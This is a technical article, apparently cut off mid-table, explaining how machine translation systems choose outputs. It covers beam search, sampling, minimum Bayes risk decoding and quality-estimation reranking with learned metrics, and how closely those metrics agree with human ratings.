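# Decoding with learned quality metrics in machine translation, and the metric flaws it exposes

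## How translation systems choose an output and how its quality is scored

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one human language into another. Current systems are neural networks that learn from large collections of translated text. The network assigns a probability to every possible output, and a separate procedure, called decoding, selects one. For years, decoding meant searching for an output with high probability. More recently, researchers have had the system produce many candidate translations and have chosen among them with a learned metric, a second neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation. Human raters have often preferred the results, but this method also finds translations that the metric scores too highly. Explaining both results requires knowing what a model's probabilities measure and how closely automatic scores follow human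 judgement.

### Searching and sampling

A translation model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the source sentence x and the tokens written so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole translation y is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The last token, yₙ, marks the end of the sentence. Because the product quickly becomes tiny, researchers usually report its logarithm. A log-probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more probable sentence.

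No program can check every possible sentence to find the most probable one, so beam search approximates it. At each step, it extends a small number of partial translations by every possible next token and keeps only the most probable results, continuing until those translations end. The number kept is the beam size, and beam search with a beam size of one is greedy decoding. Typical beam sizes are small. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) used four, and the baseline in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) used five.

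Ancestral sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, without any search, so over many draws a sentence appears about as often as its probability implies. Its weakness is the tail of the distribution, where thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a small probability but together have a noticeable one. One bad draw can derail the rest of the sentence, so several variants cut off the tail. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen value p, so the set is smaller when probability is concentrated on a few tokens. Epsilon sampling drops every token whose probability falls below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.02, at most 50 tokens can remain.

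A single sample is usually worse than the beam output. Sampling is useful because samples cover a wider range of what the model can produce than the entries in a beam, which tend to resemble one another.

### Why the most probable translation is often not a good one

A wider beam finds more probable translations, but their quality falls once the beam grows large, so higher probability does not always mean higher quality. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* cites several studies of this decline, together with a 2019 finding by Stahlberg and Byrne that the most probable output is often the empty string. The formula above helps explain this finding, since every further token multiplies the total by a number below one. A long sentence also shares its probability with all the other ways of saying the same thing, while the probability of an empty output is just that of the end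 marker. Beam search with a small beam works tolerably well in part because it fails to find the most probable output.

The mismatch is subtler among real translations. Freitag and colleagues give the German sentence *Der Ausbruch sei "mit Ansage" gekommen*, which says that an outbreak had been foreseeable. Beam search produced "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", a word-for-word rendering that misses the idiom, with a log-probability of -2.82. Two human translators correctly wrote that the outbreak occurred "predictably" and "on cue", but the model gave their translations log-probabilities of -18.1 and -18.74. If these are natural logarithms, the model rated the wrong translation more than four million times as probable as either correct one. The model favours frequent words and direct renderings, which good translators often have reason to avoid.

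### Generating candidates and then ranking them

One response is to split decoding into two stages. The model first generates a pool of candidates by beam search or sampling. A ranking procedure then scores each candidate and returns the highest-scoring one. The translation model needs no retraining, and the score can come from anything that measures quality better than the model's probability does. Freitag and colleagues used a learned metric to choose English–German translations this way, and professional raters preferred them to the beam search output.

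The second stage can only choose from the candidates the first stage supplies. In the experiments of *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, rankers mostly did worse than ordinary beam search when given plain ancestral samples, but made large gains on a learned metric when given candidates from beam search or from nucleus sampling with p = 0.6. This was partly due to label smoothing, a common training technique that moves some probability from the correct token to all the others, making sampling more likely to pick unsuitable tokens. Training without it improved plain sampling considerably, but not enough to make it competitive in those experiments. Freitag and colleagues trained without label smoothing and drew 1,000 plain samples for each source sentence.

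Pools of this size seem to contain better translations than the beam output, at least according to a metric. When Freitag and colleagues used BLEURT, a learned metric, to score the English–German candidates against a human translation, the beam output had a median rank of 181 out of 1,000.

The scheme has also been used with large language models. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the yearly competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In this system, a language model writes candidates one after another, using a prompt that asks for refinement. Other language-model calls then compare the candidates in pairs, and a round-robin vote determines the output.

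### How people rate translations

Any claim that one candidate translation is better than another ultimately rests on human ratings, which researchers collect in several ways. In direct assessment, the oldest method still in wide use, a rater gives a translation a single score. This is quick, but the score does not show what was wrong with the translation.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark every error in a segment (a sentence or short passage) and give each error a category, such as mistranslation or omission, and a severity. A major error counts for 5 points, a minor one for 1 point and a minor punctuation error for 0.1. Freitag and colleagues report the total as a penalty, so lower is better, and an average of 1 corresponds to one minor error per sentence. WMT (2025) uses the same weights with a minus sign, treats critical errors as major ones, and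 gives an untranslated segment a flat -25. Because the scale has no floor, a long segment translated with six major errors gets -30, which is worse than the score for leaving it untranslated.

MQM scores also show that probability can be a poor guide to quality over a whole test set. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German test, the beam output averaged 2.03 penalty points and a human translation 0.39, although the human translation had a much lower average log-probability (-38.0 against -11.5). Lower probability did not mean better quality from German to English, where the human translation was again much less probable but scored slightly worse than the beam output (0.447 against 0.345) and turned out to contain critical errors.

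Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a compromise between the two methods. Annotators mark where the errors are and how severe they are, without sorting them into categories, and then score the whole segment on a slider from 0 to 100. In the 2025 guidelines, 0 meant "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". Marking errors first is meant to make annotators look closely before they choose a score. WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs in 2025 and MQM for the other two. For 2026 it moved to a contrastive form of ESA, in which annotators judge several translations at once. Garland and Berger (2026) point out in *Pterodactyl* that nobody could know beforehand how the change would affect the scores.

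Human ratings are noisy, whatever the protocol. Tencent's technical report *Hy-MT3* (2026) describes a trial in which ten annotators scored the same 651 Chinese–English translations from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. An automatic metric that disagrees with one annotator may agree with another, so perfect agreement with human ratings is not a sensible target.

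### Lexical and learned metrics

A decoder cannot wait for human raters. It needs a score for every candidate within seconds, and only an automatic metric can supply one.

Lexical metrics measure how much of a candidate's text also appears in a reference, which is a human translation of the same source. For each length from one to four words, BLEU computes the share of the candidate's word sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the candidate is too short. chrF makes a similar comparison with sequences of characters, so a different word ending lowers the score less. Both metrics can give a correct paraphrase a low score because its wording differs from the reference, and neither uses the source. In the English–German test above, the beam output scored 34.3 BLEU against one human translation, while a second human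 translation scored only 31.5, although the MQM raters found the human version far better. BLEURT ranked the two correctly, giving the beam output 71.6 and the human translation 75.6.

BERTScore and YiSi-1 fall between lexical and learned metrics. They compare words by the vectors that a pretrained language model assigns to them in context, so synonyms can match, but they are not trained on human ratings.

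Learned metrics have. Their developers take a pretrained language model and train it further to reproduce the scores that people gave to past translations, most of them the outputs of systems that competed at WMT. The main families differ in what they read and in which ratings they learned from:

- BLEURT reads the candidate and the reference together, without the source. The first version that Freitag and colleagues used had learned from WMT ratings of 2015 to 2018. The second added the ratings of 2019 and some artificial examples, among them random sentence pairs, because the first had seen too few of the very bad translations that turn up in a pool of samples.
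- COMET reads the source, the candidate and the reference, turns each into a vector and computes a score from the vectors. The widely used COMET-22 learned from direct assessments.
- MetricX-25, from 2025, starts from Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters. It learns first from direct assessments, rescaled to even out differences between raters, and then from a mixture of direct assessments and MQM scores. A label in the input marks which kind of score the metric should predict.

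Quality estimation (QE) metrics score a translation without a reference. COMETKiwi has much the same training data as COMET-22 but reads only the source and the candidate, and MetricX-25 exists in versions with and without a reference. Scoring without a reference is harder because the metric must infer the meaning from the source alone. The distinction matters for decoding because a system translating a new sentence has no human reference. It can rank its candidates with a QE metric, or it can use a reference-based metric with its own samples as references.

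Researchers have recently started using large language models alongside these metrics. They can prompt a model to grade a translation without training it on ratings.

### Agreement with human raters, by system and by segment

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human scores at two levels. At system level, they average each translation system's scores over a test set and check whether the metric ranks the systems as people do. At segment level, they check whether the metric ranks several translations of the same passage as people do.

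Metrics are better at ranking systems than at ranking translations of a single segment. If a metric scores some segments too high and others too low, the errors largely cancel in an average over hundreds of segments. Decoding compares candidates for a single source sentence, so an error on one candidate can decide the choice. A metric may therefore be good enough to compare systems but still be a poor guide to choosing between candidates. Even segment-level tests are probably easier than decoding, since they compare the outputs of different systems, whereas the candidates in a pool usually come from one model and differ less.

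In 2025, WMT evaluated metrics at both system and segment level. At system level it used soft pairwise accuracy, which takes every pair of systems and compares two p-values for the hypothesis that one system beats the other, one computed from human scores and one from the metric's scores. Each pair contributes one minus the difference between the two p-values. If the human scores give 0.45, which leaves the pair nearly undecided, and the metric gives 0.02, the pair contributes only 0.57. At segment level WMT used pairwise accuracy with tie calibration, which is the share of all pairs of translations of the same source where the metric and the human scores agree that one is better or that the two are equal. Metrics rarely give exactly equal scores, so the procedure fits a threshold for each metric and counts any smaller difference as a tie.

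In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) applied both measures to 48 metrics, using the output of about 20 translation systems per language pair. The table shows a selection of the results, averaged over the 14 language pairs with reference translations.

| Metric | Type | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
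| GPT-4.1 | language model as judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | reasoning model as judge, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | word vectors, with reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | lexical, with reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | learned, with reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | learned, with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | learned, no reference | 0.681 | 0.524 |
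| Sentinel-cand | control: sees only the candidate | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | learned, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | control: sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The two controls help interpret the right-hand column. Sentinel-src receives only the source, so it gives every candidate translation of that source the same score. Its 0.193 is therefore the share of pairs that the human raters left tied. Guessing at random without ever predicting a tie would score about 0.40, and the year's best metric scored 0.558. Sentinel-cand receives only the translation, so it cannot check whether the translation is faithful to the source. It still scored 0.494, and COMETKiwi-22 did no better.

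chrF and YiSi-1 unexpectedly came out ahead of the trained metrics, which had led in recent years. Lavie and colleagues do not claim to have explained this result. They had chosen difficult source texts, the segments were longer than before, and many of the languages were new to the task. They did identify one contributing cause, which is that some of the competing translation systems had been tuned on learned metrics. When the organisers removed systems likely to have been tuned this way, the system-level agreement of COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while that of chrF hardly changed. The organisers of the translation task had similarly warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores might favour systems that rerank their candidates.

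The result also supports lexical metrics less strongly than it appears to. These metrics depend heavily on the reference. The system-level agreement of lexical and word-vector metrics was 0.14 to 0.16 lower for the language pairs with the worst references than for those with the best, while that of COMET-22 was 0.04 lower. A decoder has no human reference, so the rows for QE metrics are the most relevant to decoding. The table does not show how well reference-based metrics would do with a system's own samples as references.

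Many metrics also missed gross failures. Some systems produced output in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified translations with an ESA score below 10, using the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. For English–Serbian, a second human annotator scored 86% and the best metric 74%. For English–Arabic, the figures were 98% and 84%, but the source-only control scored 76%, so the best metric added little.

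The 2026 figures are available only second-hand, from *Hy-MT3*, which reproduces selected results from the WMT 2026 evaluation task for eight language pairs alongside those of Tencent's own metric. The segment-level values cannot be compared with those from 2025 because the measure is now a correlation between score differences. The human scores come from the new contrastive protocol. Language-model judges now lead at both segment and system level. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.736 at segment level and 0.924 at system level, against 0.601 and 0.890 for chrF. COMET-22 and COMETKiwi-22, both of the type commonly used in decoding experiments, scored 0.610 and 0.426 at segment level.

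## Minimum Bayes risk decoding with a learned metric

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding lets a system use a reference-based metric without a human reference by treating the model's own samples as pseudo-references. It scores every candidate against each pseudo-reference, averages the scores and returns the candidate with the highest average. The name comes from statistical decision theory, where risk means expected loss. If the loss is the negative of the metric score, minimising risk means maximising the expected score.

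Researchers used minimum Bayes risk decoding in parsing and speech recognition before Kumar and Byrne brought it to machine translation in 2004, as Eikema and Aziz (2021) recount in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*. For years afterwards, most systems took both candidates and pseudo-references from the best outputs of a beam search. In 2020 Eikema and Aziz replaced these with independent samples from a neural model, using at most 30 per sentence. The utility metrics were still mostly lexical, and Freitag and colleagues were the first to combine sampling with neural metrics.

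### From human references to the model's own samples

A source sentence x has many acceptable translations. Let P_human(r | x) be the probability that a human translator would write r, and let u(h, r) be the score that the utility metric gives candidate h when r is the reference. The ideal choice is the candidate with the highest expected score over everything human translators might write:

E_human(h) = Σ P_human(r | x) · u(h, r), summed over all possible r

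Nobody knows P_human. Training moves the model's distribution towards it, so MBR decoding puts the model's probabilities in its place:

E_model(h) = Σ P_model(r | x) · u(h, r)

This sum still runs over every possible sentence. Drawing m samples r₁ to rₘ from the model turns it into an average that a computer can calculate:

MBR(h) = (1/m) · [u(h, r₁) + u(h, r₂) + … + u(h, rₘ)]

The last formula doesn't include the model's probabilities, but they still affect the result because a more probable sentence appears more often among independent samples. Freitag and colleagues kept duplicates in their lists for this reason. The average is an unbiased estimate of E_model only if the pseudo-references come from ancestral sampling. When Eikema and Aziz used nucleus samples or beam outputs as pseudo-references, the estimates shifted visibly. Several of the later experiments described below still use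 epsilon samples.

Searching for the most probable translation is a special case of this rule. If u is 1 when two sentences are identical and 0 otherwise, a candidate's expected score is its own probability, so MBR picks the most probable sentence. This metric gives even a close paraphrase a score of 0. With a graded metric, ten rewordings of the same good translation raise each other's average scores, while an empty output resembles none of them and scores badly even if it is the most probable sentence.

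### A worked example

In this example, four samples, A to D, serve as both candidates and pseudo-references. The scores are invented, and the metric is symmetric, so A scored against B gets the same value as B against A.

| Candidate | against A | against B | against C | against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.80 | – | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.74 | – | 0.38 | 0.63 |
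| D | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 | – | 0.40 |

A wins with an average of (0.80 + 0.78 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.66, and the outlier D comes last with 0.40. The table leaves out each candidate's comparison with itself. Including these comparisons would not change the order as long as the metric gives every identical pair the same score.

A metric like this one compares the two translations without using the source, so D would get the same average whether it was nonsense or the only sample that got an idiom right. The margin at the top is also small, and B would have won if the metric had scored the pair B and C at 0.77 instead of 0.74.

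Repeating a candidate also raises its average score. If the model had produced D three times and the metric gave identical sentences a score of 1, each copy of D would average 0.64, and no other candidate would average above 0.56. MBR decoding therefore filters out a model's occasional mistakes but selects a mistake that the model makes often enough.

### Three pitfalls

Before running any experiments, Freitag and colleagues named three ways the substitution could go wrong. The model may be poor, so that its samples are a bad guide to what human translators would write. The metric may be unreliable when the pseudo-references are weak, since its developers built and tested it with careful human references. The metric may also be unreliable on the translations that decoding selects, because nobody had checked it on translations of that kind. A candidate could then score well even against a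 real human reference and still disappoint human readers.

Scoring the selected outputs against a real human reference can reveal a poor model or problems caused by weak pseudo-references. But because the score comes from the same metric used to select the outputs, only human raters can reveal that the metric overrates them.

Theoretical work has since put part of this list into a formula. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, study the regret, which is the expected score of the ideal choice minus that of the actual choice, both under the human distribution. For n samples they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

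regret ≤ 3 · √(log(1/δ) / n) + (36/n) · √(d · log d) + 2 · W(P_human, P_model)

Here d is the number of dimensions in the vectors that the metric uses to represent sentences. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much the model's distribution would have to change to match the human one. The terms containing n are sampling error. For large n the square-root term dominates, and halving it takes four times as many samples. W does not depend on n, so more samples do not reduce the error from a poor model. Another result in the paper covers metrics that differ from the true utility, which adds an error term that does not shrink with n either. Extra computation therefore reduces only the sampling error, which is not one of the three pitfalls.

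The guarantee assumes that the metric is an inner product of two sentence vectors, and Ichihara and colleagues point out that COMET and MetricX do not have this form. The bound is also very loose. With vectors of 768 dimensions, a common size, the second term alone is about 2.6 at 1,000 samples, although the regret cannot exceed 1. The proof helps explain why results improve with more samples, but it gives no usable estimate of the error in a real system.

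### What professional raters found in 2022

Freitag and colleagues tested the method on English–German and German–English news. Their model had 375 million parameters and was trained on about 57 million sentence pairs. They drew 1,000 samples for each source sentence and used them as both candidates and pseudo-references. The utility metrics for MBR decoding were sentence-level BLEU, chrF, YiSi and two versions of BLEURT. Four professional translators for English–German and five for German–English then marked errors under MQM. In the table, lower MQM scores are better, and BLEU compares each output with one human translation.

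| Output | MQM, English–German | BLEU, English–German | MQM, German–English | BLEU, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.03 | 34.3 | 0.345 | 33.1 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.86 | 34.7 | 0.323 | 33.3 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.14 | 34.2 | 0.380 | 32.5 |
| MBR with YiSi | 2.45 | 34.2 | 0.307 | 32.6 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.1 | 1.57 | 29.2 | 0.302 | 28.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.2 | 1.66 | 25.4 | 0.272 | 28.4 |

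In English-to-German translation, both BLEURT versions significantly reduced the error score. The better of the two closed 28% of the gap between beam search and the human translation, which had scored 0.39. BLEU fell by as much as nine points, so judging by BLEU alone would have favored beam search over the better translations.

MBR decoding with the lexical metrics or YiSi changed the translations much less. These metrics reward wording that many samples share, which is close to what beam search finds anyway. The MBR output chosen with BLEU had a BLEU overlap of 77 with the beam output, compared with only 40 for the output chosen with BLEURT 0.2. The two human translations overlapped even less, so a low overlap is normal between competent translations.

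The German translations improved because they had fewer major errors of several kinds. With BLEURT 0.2, terms unsuited to the context fell from 151 to 98, mistranslations from 70 to 58, awkward phrasing from 66 to 46 and omissions from 18 to 7. Freitag and colleagues left out the categories in which the two outputs had similar counts, so these figures show which errors became less common, not the overall error rate.

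The gain from German to English was not significant. The beam output already averaged about a third of a minor error per sentence, which left little to improve.

With every utility metric, the MBR output scored higher than the beam output on that metric against a real human reference, so the model was evidently good enough for its samples to stand in for human translations. Raters confirmed that the MBR output selected with BLEURT 0.2 was better than the beam output, but the metric overstated the improvement. BLEURT 0.2 had ranked the second human translation above the beam output, as the raters did. Yet it gave the MBR output 79.0, more than the human translation's 75.6, although the raters still rated the human translation much higher.

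These results supported decoding with learned metrics, but they come from 2022 translation models. Later human evaluations of other systems did not always show a gain, and researchers have traced errors in sentence length and numbers to MBR decoding with particular metrics.

### When the model is too weak

Freitag and colleagues repeated the English–German experiment with a model of 93 million parameters, about a quarter of the original size. To save money, they used a simpler human evaluation in which three professional translators scored each segment from 0 (worst) to 6 (best).

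MBR decoding with BLEURT 0.2 raised the large model's human score from 4.47 to 4.67 but lowered the small model's from 4.31 to 3.55. The small model's beam output was not much worse than the large model's, so the drop came from the small model's samples and how BLEURT scored them. Its BLEURT score still rose from 69.7 to 70.5, so an evaluation using only BLEURT would have shown a small improvement.

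### What the candidates and the pseudo-references each contribute

Each sample serves both as a candidate translation that the system might return and as a pseudo-reference that helps to score the other samples. The formula does not require the same samples for both roles. Freitag and colleagues separated the roles by mixing samples from their large and small models, and measured the result with BLEURT 0.2 against a human reference.

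| Candidates from | Pseudo-references from | BLEURT 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| large model | large model | 79.0 |
| large model | small model | 76.2 |
| small model | large model | 73.0 |
| small model | small model | 70.5 |

Weak candidates do more harm than weak pseudo-references. This is plausible because errors in individual pseudo-references partly cancel in the average, whereas the system can only return a translation that is among the candidates. No human raters judged the two mixed settings. The table is better evidence for the order of the settings than for the size of the differences, given how misleading BLEURT was about the small model.

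With 1,000 candidates and only five pseudo-references, minimum Bayes risk decoding scored much higher than beam search in BLEURT. When Freitag and colleagues reduced the candidates and pseudo-references together, eight random samples were enough to beat beam search from English to German, and 13 from German to English. Random subsets also did better than subsets of the most probable samples, which tend to resemble the beam output.

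An average over many pseudo-references can be steadier than a comparison with one human translation. Freitag and colleagues used one of their two human translations to pick the best of the 1,000 candidates, then ranked that pick by its BLEURT score against the other translation. Its median rank was 18, compared with 8 for the MBR choice, which was made without a human translation. Translators often word the same sentence differently, so a choice based on a single reference depends on one person's wording.

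Eikema and Aziz also treated candidates and pseudo-references separately. Their utility metric was BEER, which learns from human ratings but has no neural network. They recommend using ancestral samples as pseudo-references to keep the estimate unbiased. Candidates can come from any source. Nucleus sampling produced a larger share of promising candidates than ancestral sampling, and combining candidates from beam search, nucleus sampling and ancestral sampling gave the best results overall.

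When Eikema and Aziz increased the number of samples from 30 to 405, both BEER and BLEU rose steadily. They concluded that MBR decoding avoids the problem seen in beam search, where widening the beam eventually lowers quality. They had no human ratings, but the rise in BLEU supports their conclusion because decoding did not optimise it. They also considered the risk that a bad translation might score well because of a quirk in the metric, and judged it small because the model is unlikely to give such translations much probability. That argument weakens as the number of samples grows. A sentence with a probability of one in a thousand has a 63% chance of appearing at least once among 1,000 samples, and it needs to appear only once to become a candidate.

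### The cost, and two ways to reduce it

With n candidates and m pseudo-references, MBR decoding needs n · m metric scores. If the same samples serve as both, the number of scores is the square of the number of samples, so the 1,000 samples above required a million scores for every source sentence. The easiest way to reduce this number is to use fewer pseudo-references. Eikema and Aziz got better BEER scores from 1,005 candidates with 100 pseudo-references than from 405 samples in both roles, with 100,500 comparisons instead of 164,025. They also tried filtering the candidates with a fast measure of word overlap, so that the slower metric scored only the 50 most promising.

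The computation needed for each comparison depends on the metric's design. COMET computes a separate vector for each sentence, so a system can run the large network once per sentence, store the vectors and compare pairs with a much smaller network. BLEURT has to run in full for every pair.

Vamvas and Sennrich (2024), in *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*, use the stored vectors to avoid pairwise comparison altogether. For COMET the procedure has three steps:

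1. Turn the source, every candidate and every pseudo-reference into a vector.
2. Average the vectors of all the pseudo-references into one.
3. Score each candidate once, using the average vector as its reference.

The computation now grows with n + m. This is an approximation because a neural network's score for an average input generally differs from the average of its scores. The average vector also may not correspond to any actual sentence. For chrF, the method averages the counts of character sequences instead, with practically no loss. The method does not work with BLEURT, which has no separate vector for the reference.

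Vamvas and Sennrich tested aggregation in four translation directions, with 1,024 samples per segment and COMET-22 as the utility metric. They evaluated the translations with BLEURT, which decoding had not optimised. Full MBR decoding took 27.9 seconds per segment and scored 74.9. Aggregation took 5.9 seconds and scored 74.7, while beam search took 0.2 seconds and scored 73.2. When they used the average vector only to select the best 20 candidates, then chose among them with full MBR decoding, the process took 6.3 seconds and again scored 74.9.

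Full MBR decoding with only 256 samples took 2.9 seconds, half as long as aggregation over 1,024 samples, and scored slightly higher, at 74.8. Aggregation makes scoring faster, but most of the remaining time then goes into producing the samples.

Another approach is to stop spending comparisons on candidates that have almost no chance of winning. Cheng and Vlachos (2023), in *Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning*, start with up to 256 candidates from beam search and, for COMET, only eight pseudo-references. They then proceed in rounds:

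1. Score the remaining candidates against the pseudo-references drawn so far, and note the current leader.
2. Imitate other possible draws by resampling the pseudo-references 500 times. Each resample has the same size as the original list and may contain a pseudo-reference several times or not at all. This requires no new metric scores, because the existing ones only need averaging again.
3. Remove every candidate that matches or beats the leader in no more than 1% of the resamples.
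4. Double the number of pseudo-references and repeat, until one candidate remains or the number reaches 256.

A very small first sample saves the most computation, but the resamples then reflect only a few pseudo-references, so the method may eliminate the candidate that would otherwise have won.

On German–English text, pruning reduced the number of COMET scores computed per sentence from 65,082 to 3,831, and the average COMET score of the output stayed at 78.37. Pruned and full decoding returned the same translation in 85% of cases. Cheng and Vlachos had bilingual readers compare translations that differed. In 125 judgements, the readers called 35 ties and preferred full decoding 48 times and pruned decoding 42 times, a difference that was not significant.

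Pruning reduced the total time by much less than it reduced the number of scores computed. Translating 100 sentences took 211 seconds with pruning and 398 without it, compared with 27 for beam search. Pruning cut the time spent scoring pairs from 193 seconds to 13, but the system still had to generate the samples and compute their vectors.

### Large language models as translators

Generating candidates takes up an even larger share of the running time when the translator is a large language model. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, ran MBR decoding with COMET-22 as the utility metric and up to 512 candidates from three language models, two of them specialised for translation. Confidence-based pruning, which had nearly halved the running time in 2023, made the whole process only 2 to 5% faster.

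Their own method generates fewer candidates. It draws them eight at a time and recalculates the best average score after each batch. After every eight batches, it stops if the highest and lowest of the last eight best scores differ by no more than 0.001, so easy sentences can stop at 64 candidates. This made the process 1.47 to 2.66 times as fast. Most scores on four automatic metrics, one of them a language-model judge, were statistically equivalent to those with all 512 candidates.

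A stable score indicates only that the search has settled, and the translation may still be poor. The main comparison is between fast and slow MBR decoding, so it doesn't measure how much either improves on the language models' ordinary output. No human raters took part. The method is in use despite the computation it requires. Chen and colleagues report that nearly all the top systems in recent WMT translation competitions chose among candidates in some way, either when translating or when preparing training data.

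Researchers have also applied MBR decoding to language models that judge translations. In *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) had a language model mark the errors in a translation up to 256 times and kept the annotation most similar to the others. The standard similarity measure gave a score of zero when one annotation contained no errors and the other marked even a single minor one. With a graded measure that removed this flaw, the chosen annotations agreed significantly better with human annotators about where the errors were. The evaluation used the same graded measure that decoding had maximised, although it compared the output with human annotations. To avoid the extra computation, the team trained a model to reproduce the selected annotations with greedy decoding.

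### Reversing the comparison and replacing the reference

Unlike the metric in the worked example, many metrics are not symmetric. BLEU and COMET can give a different score when the candidate and the reference are swapped, but ordinary MBR decoding compares them in only one direction. In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) rewrite the rule as a product of four terms, two for the directions of comparison and two for the overall weights of the candidate and the pseudo-reference, and ordinary MBR decoding uses only two of the four.

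In 12 translation tests with 256 samples per sentence, giving more weight to the reverse direction lowered the results with BLEU and chrF and, over most of the range, with COMET. With BERTScore, moderate increases raised them. The best weighting therefore depends on the utility metric. Each test measured success with the metric it had optimised, so the results show how to reach a higher score but not whether readers would notice any difference.

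A more radical variant replaces the pseudo-references with alternative versions of the source sentence. In *Unveiling the Power of Source*, Lyu, Kamigaito and colleagues (2025) generate these versions by paraphrasing the source or by translating a translation back into the source language. A QE metric scores each candidate against these versions, and the method selects the candidate with the highest average score. This source-based MBR decoding extends QE reranking, which scores each candidate against the original source only. Averaging over several wordings should make the choice less dependent on the metric's sensitivity to any one of them. Lyu and colleagues report that the method outperformed both QE reranking and standard MBR decoding. Averaging would not correct for an error that the QE metric fails to detect with every version of the source.

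## Reranking with a quality estimator

A QE metric scores a candidate against the source alone, so a system can use one to choose a translation without pseudo-references. QE reranking independently gives each candidate y a score f(x, y), where x is the source, and returns the candidate with the highest score.

In the worked example, MBR decoding ranked sample A first and the outlier D last. To show how reranking with a quality estimator differs, the table adds invented scores from two QE metrics for the same four samples.

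| Candidate | MBR average | First QE metric | Second QE metric | Mean of the two QE scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.685 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Reranking with the first metric picks D, no matter how little it resembles the other samples. This is the right choice if D is the only sample that translates an idiom correctly. But if D is a fluent sentence about something else and the metric overrates it, reranking still picks D. Averaging the two metrics ranks A first and D last, but it protects against such errors only when the metrics make different mistakes.

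### Weighting several metrics

The general form of the rule adds up K metrics, each with its own weight, and usually the translation model's log-probability as well:

score(y) = w₁ · f₁(x, y) + … + w_K · f_K(x, y) + w₀ · log p(y | x)

With a positive weight, the last term lowers the scores of candidates to which the model assigns low probability. Developers tune the weights on a validation set of source sentences with human translations. The usual algorithm, minimum error rate training (MERT), adjusts one weight at a time and keeps the value at which the reranked output scores best on a reference-based metric. The system needs human references only for this tuning. For new text, it reranks candidates using QE metrics and log-probabilities.

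Reranking N candidates requires N scores with a single QE metric and N · K scores with a weighted sum of K metrics. With 1,000 candidates and four QE metrics, that is 4,000 scores, compared with a million for MBR decoding that uses the same 1,000 samples as both candidates and references. The difference in running time is smaller when the MBR metric allows sentence vectors to be reused.

Even N runs of a large network take time. Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues (2025), in *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*, trained a version of COMET that outputs a provisional score after each of its 24 layers, together with an estimate of how far that score lies from the final one. Reranking then works as follows:

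1. Run the first layer on every candidate.
2. Add a multiple of the estimated error to each provisional score, which gives an optimistic value for each candidate.
3. Run one more layer on the candidate with the highest optimistic value, and update its score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the computing budget runs out, then return the candidate with the highest current score.

The method drops poor candidates after a few layers, and it roughly halved the computation with little loss. It aims to find the candidate that the full metric would choose, so it can't be a better guide to quality than that metric. On Zouhar and colleagues' test data, the scores of an ordinary reference-free COMET model correlated with human scores at only 0.33.

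### One metric and 1,000 unfiltered samples

In their English–German experiment, Freitag and colleagues also tested QE reranking on the same 1,000 plain samples per sentence that they used for MBR decoding. They reranked the samples with two versions of COMET-QE, the best QE metrics in the WMT evaluations of 2020 and 2021. The human ratings again run from 0 to 6.

| Output | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | BLEU | Human rating |
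|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 39.7 | 11.4 | 31.5 | – |
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 34.3 | 4.47 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.2 | 43.4 | 10.8 | 25.4 | 4.67 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE 2020 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 4.05 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE 2021 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 15.2 | 3.44 |

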